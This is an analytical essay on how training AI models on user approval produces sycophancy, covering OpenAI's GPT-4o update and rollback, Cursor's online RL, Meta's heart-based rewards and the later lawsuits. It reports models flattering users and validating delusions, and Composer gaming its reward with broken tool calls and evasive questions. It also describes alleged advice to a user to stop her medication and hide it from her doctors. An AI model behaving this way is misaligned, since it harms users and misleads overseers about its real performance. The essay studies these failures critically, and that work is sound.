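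The example covers only conversations in which honesty conflicts with agreeing with the user. When a user's plan is good, an honest reply also pleases the user, and both rewards favour it. When a user asks for working code, flattery makes little difference. A large set of test questions can consist almost entirely of cases like these.

### The decision to launch

Engineers made many versions of the April update with slightly different recipes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed them down to the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety and tested these on some of its users. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it the next day.

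By the time OpenAI had to decide, it had the following evidence.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best candidates |
| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
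| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model felt in conversation | Slightly "off" |
| Sycophancy test | – | None in the release process |

OpenAI wrote that it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, prohibited it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised this omission in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* and asked what tests would have shown if the company had run them. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and Georgetown Law points to public sets of test questions.

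A sycophancy test might not have caught the problem, however. Williams and colleagues had trained models to encourage harmful behaviour in particular users and found that these models scored about the same as the original model on existing sycophancy tests. The April model would probably have been easier to catch because it praised nearly everyone.

Accounts differ on how clearly staff warned about the update. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The Times reported that the Model Behavior team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, and the Times places this before the release. Both accounts could be true if the word "sycophancy" never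 got from the Slack channel into the formal review. But if the Times has the timing right, OpenAI's description of the warning as a vague feeling omits a lot. Georgetown Law has asked what internal reports existed and who approved the release, and OpenAI hasn't said.

Lambert is fairly sympathetic to the people who made the decision. He thinks they had perhaps hundreds of measurements, nearly all favourable, and he points out that new models often feel odd in ways that are hard to pin down. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how often testers had been uneasy about earlier versions that turned out fine. If they objected to every version, ignoring them once more would be understandable. Still, OpenAI would have lost very little by waiting, because it expected the update to be subtle and the version already in use worked.

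Lambert says that a surprising number of respected people in his field believed OpenAI had wanted a flattering model all along. He disagrees and attributes the flattery to a simple error in training and evaluation. He adds that, judging from his conversations with people who train models' behaviour at several companies, they aren't thinking about increasing retention at all. However, the Times reported that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. If flattery brings people back, a company that picks the version with the best return rate will tend to pick a flattering one, even if nobody there wants flattery.

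Georgetown Law also connects the release with safety staff departures over the previous year and with reports of shorter safety testing. Both may be relevant background, but Georgetown Law cites nothing that links either to this update. The people who objected were still employed and were heard before the launch.

### User approval as both reward and test

OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users both to train the model and as one of the measures in its A/B test. If users rate agreeable replies too highly, the training will make replies more agreeable, and the test will then indicate that users are happier.

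In the invented example, raising the weight on thumbs from 0.3 to 0.5 reduced candid replies from 95% to 47%, or by about 48 percentage points. On questions of this kind, the average thumbs score would rise by about 0.43 (0.9 × 0.48), while the average primary score would fall by about 0.29 (0.6 × 0.48). An A/B test that measured only thumbs would show the rise in thumbs scores but not the fall in primary scores. In this example, the more a developer overweights approval in training, the better the test result looks.

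OpenAI tested the model on side-by-side preferences and return visits, which are different measures from the thumbs-up ratings used in training. But all three can share the same bias, since a person who gives a thumbs-up for praise may also prefer the flattering reply in a comparison and come back the next day. The A/B test could still catch many other faults, such as refusing ordinary requests or writing broken code, because users would have complained and the scores would have fallen.

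OpenAI had relied on users' preferences in this way before. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that experiments and feedback showed they tended to prefer the new version. It said it would like to explain exactly how the replies differed, but that how to measure and describe such changes was still a research problem. Choosing a model without fully knowing why users prefer it can work, as long as the reason is a good one.

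The A/B test favoured the model, but the public rejected it. One possible explanation is that most people did like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the people who hated it were OpenAI's "most vocal users", and Lambert wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. Another is that people enjoy compliments at first but find them grating after many repetitions. OpenAI's remark about short-term feedback fits the second explanation better.

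If people tire of flattery, a longer A/B test would have shown it, but if most people go on enjoying it, the model would have passed again and OpenAI would have had more confidence in the result. OpenAI has said only that a "small number" of users took part in the test it ran, not how long the test lasted or how their ratings changed from day to day.

The staff testers judged the model against the behaviour OpenAI wanted, so their verdict didn't depend on users' approval. OpenAI later wrote that the testers had been "picking up on a blind spot in our other evals and metrics".

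### The version that came back

OpenAI said it had restored "the previous GPT‑4o version", but other accounts differ on which version that was. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from 20 November 2024, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries say it was a late March 2025 version that staff called GG.

The release notes suggest that the rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o, not the November one. OpenAI lists general updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 29 January, 27 March and 25 April 2025, and on 29 April it announced that it had reverted "the most recent update". Undoing only the April update would restore the March version, whereas a return to the November version would have undone all three. The confusion may have come from OpenAI's version names for outside developers. In March it told them that it would bring the latest improvements to a dated version in the coming weeks, so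 the November version may have been the newest one with a date in its name.

People had complained about the March version too. On Sunday 27 April, according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying", which covers the March update as well as April's. eWeek reported that the problem seemed to stem from the March update. According to the Times, OpenAI didn't want to go back any further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore returned hundreds of millions of people to the March version, which Altman had just criticised for flattery.

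If the thumbs reward first appeared in the April update, it can't explain why the March version was already sycophantic, so something earlier must have contributed. It could have been the ordinary comparisons by paid raters, which Sharma and colleagues had found to favour agreement to some extent, some earlier use of user feedback, or the habit of choosing whichever version users preferred. OpenAI also said that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The April changes, including the thumbs reward, more likely worsened an existing tendency than created it.

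According to the Times, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The article doesn't give exact dates, so some of these conversations may have taken place before the March update. A few emails can't show how common such conversations were, but they do suggest that rolling back to a March version wouldn't have ended them.

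### What OpenAI promised to change

In its two posts, OpenAI promised changes to how it trains, tests and announces updates:

- **Blocking launches.** Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can stop a release even when the A/B test looks good.
- **Testing for sycophancy.** OpenAI would add sycophancy tests to its release process, improve its other offline and A/B tests and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec.
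- **Hands-on testing.** The judgment of staff who try out a model would count for more in the final decision.
- **Early volunteers.** Some updates would go first to users who opt in to an "alpha" phase and give direct feedback.
- **Training.** OpenAI would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", and steer models away from sycophancy in training and in system prompts.
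- **User control.** People would be able to choose among several default personalities and correct the model during a conversation.
- **Announcements.** The company would tell users about even subtle updates and list known limitations.

The first promise most directly addresses what happened in April, because it lets a judgment that doesn't depend on users' approval overrule one that does. OpenAI didn't say who would make that judgment or how serious an objection would have to be. In April the company had considered the testers' concerns before releasing the update, so the promise's effect depends largely on whether the same people would decide differently next time.

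The alpha phase could easily repeat the old mistake. People who volunteer to try new versions of ChatGPT probably like it more than most users do, and if they enjoy flattery, asking more of them just measures the same bias more precisely. Written comments would be more useful than extra thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, since a volunteer can explain that a reply was pleasant but wrong.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than immediate approval if people get tired of compliments, but it helps less when someone remains grateful for bad advice. A choice of personalities is similarly limited, because it lets people avoid flattery but also lets them ask for it.

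OpenAI defended thumbs ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and it didn't promise to stop using them as a reward. The test at Chai Research gives some support for treating complaints as more informative than praise. Reward models that learned to avoid the lowest ratings did better than one that aimed for the highest. But users can also give a thumbs-down to an unwelcome truth, so a reward based only on complaints would still carry some of the bias.

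Outsiders could check the promises about user control and announcements. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by November 2025 customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "quirky". In May 2025 OpenAI announced even a small change, a new instruction about when to generate images. In June it withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, and said that automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. The promises about training, testing and launch decisions are harder to check because they concern work inside the company. When Georgetown Law reviewed OpenAI's promises at the end of July, OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes or arranged independent verification.

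## Training on user reactions after the rollback, 2025 and 2026

Developers kept training on user reactions after the GPT-4o rollback, and at least one began doing so several times a day. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has published an unusually detailed account of how this works. Its users rarely need to press a rating button, because they show what they think of the model's code by keeping it, undoing it or complaining.

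### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a model that guesses a programmer's next edit and displays the guess as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing scores 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average score for showing a suggestion is

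0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect reactions to it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted a 28% higher share of them. They therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01) and rejected fewer.

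In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a programming assistant that edits files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, says that Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. The editor records how programmers respond to the current version. Cursor turns billions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from these sessions into reward signals, which it uses to adjust all of the model's parameters. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing important has got worse. The next cycle uses reactions to that version.

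This is very fast batch retraining, and it closes the feedback loop that the published tests at Meta and Chai Research left open. The speed is useful because a reward model trained on last year's reactions will keep rewarding a habit after users have tired of it, whereas fresh reactions can show that they have. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that training on data from an older version raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

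Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. The share of edits that stayed in the programmer's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If the first figure is a relative gain and 80 of every 100 edits had lasted before, about 82 would have lasted afterwards. Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or any margins of error. The shorter delay alone may have prevented some of those messages, because people are less patient with a slow assistant.

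These gains came on top of a much larger training effort. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the next model on coding tasks in simulated sessions and mentions no training on user reactions. Composer 2 solved 61.3% of the problems in the company's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format. Some calls are malformed and fail. Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained a malformed call, so the model could keep a difficult task out of its training data by making one.

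Suppose, for illustration, that a success scores 1 and a failure −1. On a task Composer completes 20% of the time, a proper attempt scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no score. On a task it completes 80% of the time, a proper attempt averages +0.6, so a broken call would give up that gain. Training therefore makes broken calls more common on tasks where the model is likely to fail, which is the pattern Cursor found.

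Discarding the examples can also make the log misleading. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, the average score in this example starts at 0. Once all the hard tasks end in broken calls, only the easy ones remain in the log and the average rises to 0.6, even though the model is completing fewer tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The second fault was in a part of the reward that depended on the model's edits. A clarifying question contains no edit, so it could not be penalized for bad code. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses containing edits began to fall steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, but they haven't published the new formula.

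The simplified reward for Tab suggests that a penalty for asking questions may have been missing. Showing no suggestion scores 0, which is reasonable because the programmer can keep typing. But a programmer who asks for a change and gets a question instead has to stop and answer it. If each question scored −0.1, editing would be the better choice whenever p − 0.25 is above −0.1, so the model would need a chance of success above 15% instead of 25%. Williams and colleagues had seen a similar evasion in their simulated booking service, where the chatbot sometimes asked for more details instead of admitting that the booking had failed.

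### Do real users make faults easier to catch?

Jackson and colleagues accept that a live product gives a model more opportunities to exploit its reward, but they argue that users are also more likely to notice. A simulation gives a cheating model a higher score, whereas real users have work to do and will object, so each attempt to game the reward "essentially becomes a bug report". They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both faults arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted.

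The two examples also give little support to the rest of the argument. Cursor's staff found the shortage of edits by monitoring the model, and the post doesn't credit users with exposing either fault. Staff can monitor a simulation in the same way, though in either setting they have to be watching the right measure. During Composer 2's simulated training, the team noticed that the model had started leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal, and the team adjusted the rewards. Cursor also reported unexpected reward hacking in the artificial tasks it used to train Composer 2.5.

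Cursor is also reporting on itself, so it chose which faults to describe, and nobody outside the company can tell how many it missed. Like OpenAI's tests in April 2025, its pre-release tests can catch only what they measure. For example, the Composer 2 report lists a test of whether the model refrains from editing when a user has only asked a question, which a model that edited too little would pass easily.

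Still, programming is a fairly favourable place to learn from users. Broken code usually fails soon, and Cursor says most reactions arrive within an hour of a suggested edit. Someone who gets bad advice about a marriage or an illness may not discover that it was bad for months, and may be grateful for it in the meantime. Users can misjudge code too, because they may keep an edit only because they haven't read it, and a program with a missing security check can run perfectly well. Cursor's experience therefore provides decent evidence that a developer can repair broken tool calls quickly, but little evidence about flattery.

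Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as assistants work for hours without supervision. It hopes the feedback will also become more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. It is also considering versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Each would learn from far fewer people, so a few careless or hostile users would have more influence.

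### What Meta gained from hearts, and what it lost

Meta's "Love" reactions are a much less practical signal than whether code survives. Hearts are rare, and users often give them in exchanges about personal writing or companionship. To give the reward model enough positive examples, Han and colleagues built a dataset of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had received a heart.

They chose hearts partly because people who gave them tended to return. They counted a new user as retained if the person was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the assistant. A ten-point increase in the share of first-day messages that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. A similar increase in thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. But people who already like an assistant are more likely both to give hearts and to come back,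 so this correlation doesn't show that earning more hearts would improve retention.

The training led users to give more hearts. The 28% gain for the version that weighted hearts most heavily is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain for the milder version is less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true margin is probably wider.

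The most visible change was in tone, with replies becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Their length hardly changed. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and casual company. Someone who is lonely might care much more about a cheerful tone than someone asking for a recipe.

As hearts rose, scores from the separate helpfulness model fell by 4% with the milder weight and by 16% with the heavier one. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both versions. Han and colleagues had found that hearts and helpfulness generally went together, but a correlation among ordinary replies doesn't guarantee that both will rise when a model is trained hard to increase one of them.

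Users seldom give a chatbot a heart for declining a request, even when it should decline, so the reward model trained on hearts also learned to give some valid refusals low scores. Filtering unsafe conversations out of its training data helped only marginally. Meta therefore left the filter out and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary reward signal to limit sycophancy.

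Both versions trained on hearts said goodbye too often and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Composer had drifted toward asking more questions because its reward made asking safe, whereas Meta's reward favored ending the conversation. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well on helpfulness. This would prevent a high hearts score from making up for a poor answer, as it can in a weighted sum. They left this rule for future work and judged the milder version the better compromise.

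### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. According to Digitalic's *Sycophancy*, the company presented it as less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. In one outside assessment they cite, the child-safety group Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. In another, an MIT lab found it much improved in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

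These tests cover some of the situations where it is most dangerous for a chatbot to agree with a user. They don't show whether GPT-5 is franker about a bad business plan or a weak poem, because a model could learn to recognise psychosis and still praise everything else.

Some users disliked the change because they found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In mid-October Altman said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and that ChatGPT could therefore be friendlier again. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI then took these users' preferences into account in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

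OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite a campaign called #keep4o. The campaign rejected the description of the model as "excessively flattering" and said in a statement that people relied on it for professional and creative work and for their mental stability. It also complained that OpenAI had been silently rerouting users to "safety models" without their consent.

Fortune describes the campaigners as a small group, and their messages, like thumbs ratings, don't come from a random sample of users. In April 2025 the most vocal users wanted less flattery, and by early 2026 some of the most vocal wanted GPT-4o back. A company that followed the loudest complaints would have changed direction twice. But the campaigners had thought about what they wanted and explained it at length, so their wishes can't be dismissed as careless clicks. OpenAI could try to give them some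 of what they wanted, since a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. That is harder with a single approval score that rewards both warmth and agreement.

### Growth targets and user signals

OpenAI also had a commercial reason to listen to users. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to it, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

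Altman then declared a "code red" at the beginning of December. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) describes a memo that called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising and autonomous agents. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean boosting engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. User signals also include complaints about wrong answers, so better use of them could also mean giving less weight to shallow approval.

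The Journal's article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey's *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025), also describes how OpenAI used user preferences to train GPT-4o. In passages reproduced in a web post of the same name by ziyunli, people involved in the training say that ChatGPT asked users to compare two responses millions of times a day. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of the results, a method that staff called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Early versions trained heavily this way showed little improvement on internal tests of science and reasoning. But the model was so popular that engineers kept using these user signals in later updates, despite warnings from some staff that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

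If this account is right, user approval had shaped GPT-4o well before OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings in April 2025, which would help explain why the March version was already too flattering. The account relies on unnamed sources, and it concerns comparisons between two replies, which are a different signal from a thumbs-up on a single reply.

It is unclear whether thumbs ratings are still a separate reward signal. OpenAI was using them in 2025 and didn't promise to stop after the rollback. The December memo makes it likely that user reactions of some kind still influence training, but it doesn't say which ones or how much weight they have.

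### Does flattery bring people back?

The talk of "connecting" with users assumes that they will leave a less validating chatbot. The experiments cited by *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* and OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update provide some evidence for this. But people who say they would use a sycophantic model again may not do so, and the April update differed from its predecessor in memory and other ways as well as in flattery.

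ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). GPT-5's cooler tone may have contributed, but competitors were also improving and the target may have been too ambitious, so the miss doesn't show whether a less agreeable model loses users. OpenAI could find out by randomly assigning users to one of two versions that differ only in how readily they agree, and following those users for several months.

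People who use a chatbot more aren't necessarily better off, either. In late 2024 researchers from OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often, so the chatbot didn't necessarily cause their problems. But a company that trained its chatbot to increase return visits would give extra weight to the people who were doing worst.

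### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and in August his parents filed what Digitalic calls the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in the United States. They allege that ChatGPT became his main confidant and discouraged him from talking to his mother about his distress. After they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

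More suits followed, and by June 2026 a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 related cases, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Several complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google announcement in May 2024.

In December 2025, lawyers at Hagens Berman filed a suit for the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother and himself. The suit blames the model's design, specifically the combination of sycophancy and memory. The firm's press release, *Lawsuit Filed Against OpenAI Following Murder-Suicide in Massachusetts*, alleges that ChatGPT stored his paranoid ideas and built on them over hundreds of hours. OpenAI had itself said that memory may have contributed to the April 2025 problem.

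In another case, the person harmed was someone other than the user. The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* describes a woman who alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's delusions and helped him write false psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. If that is true, he may have been satisfied with the replies, and even an honest rating from him would not have recorded the harm to her.

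On 14 October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. NDTV's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Claiming ChatGPT Harms Children* reports their claims that ChatGPT is designed to be agreeable and engaging so that users will trust it, and that it reinforces delusions and encourages dangerous behaviour. The states want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and contain long identical passages. They therefore shouldn't count as eight independent investigations. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* says all the alleged incidents may predate a version for teenagers that the company introduced in August 2026.

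Two weeks later, the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, sued OpenAI over her death in February. They allege that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop her epilepsy medication and to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died.

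All of these remain allegations. No court has established the states' claims, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), and the Raines' account has not been tested at trial either. The complaints mostly describe months-long conversations, so they concern GPT-4o's general behaviour far more than the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

Even if the plaintiffs prove that the model said what they allege, they won't have shown that training on user reactions caused it. Chatbots can also validate a delusion because of their original training data, or because their behaviour has shifted over a long conversation. To trace the harm to user feedback, someone would need an ablation, which OpenAI has not published even for the April update. The plaintiffs could request OpenAI's training records, including the weights it gave to users' approval, and a court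 could order the company to produce them.
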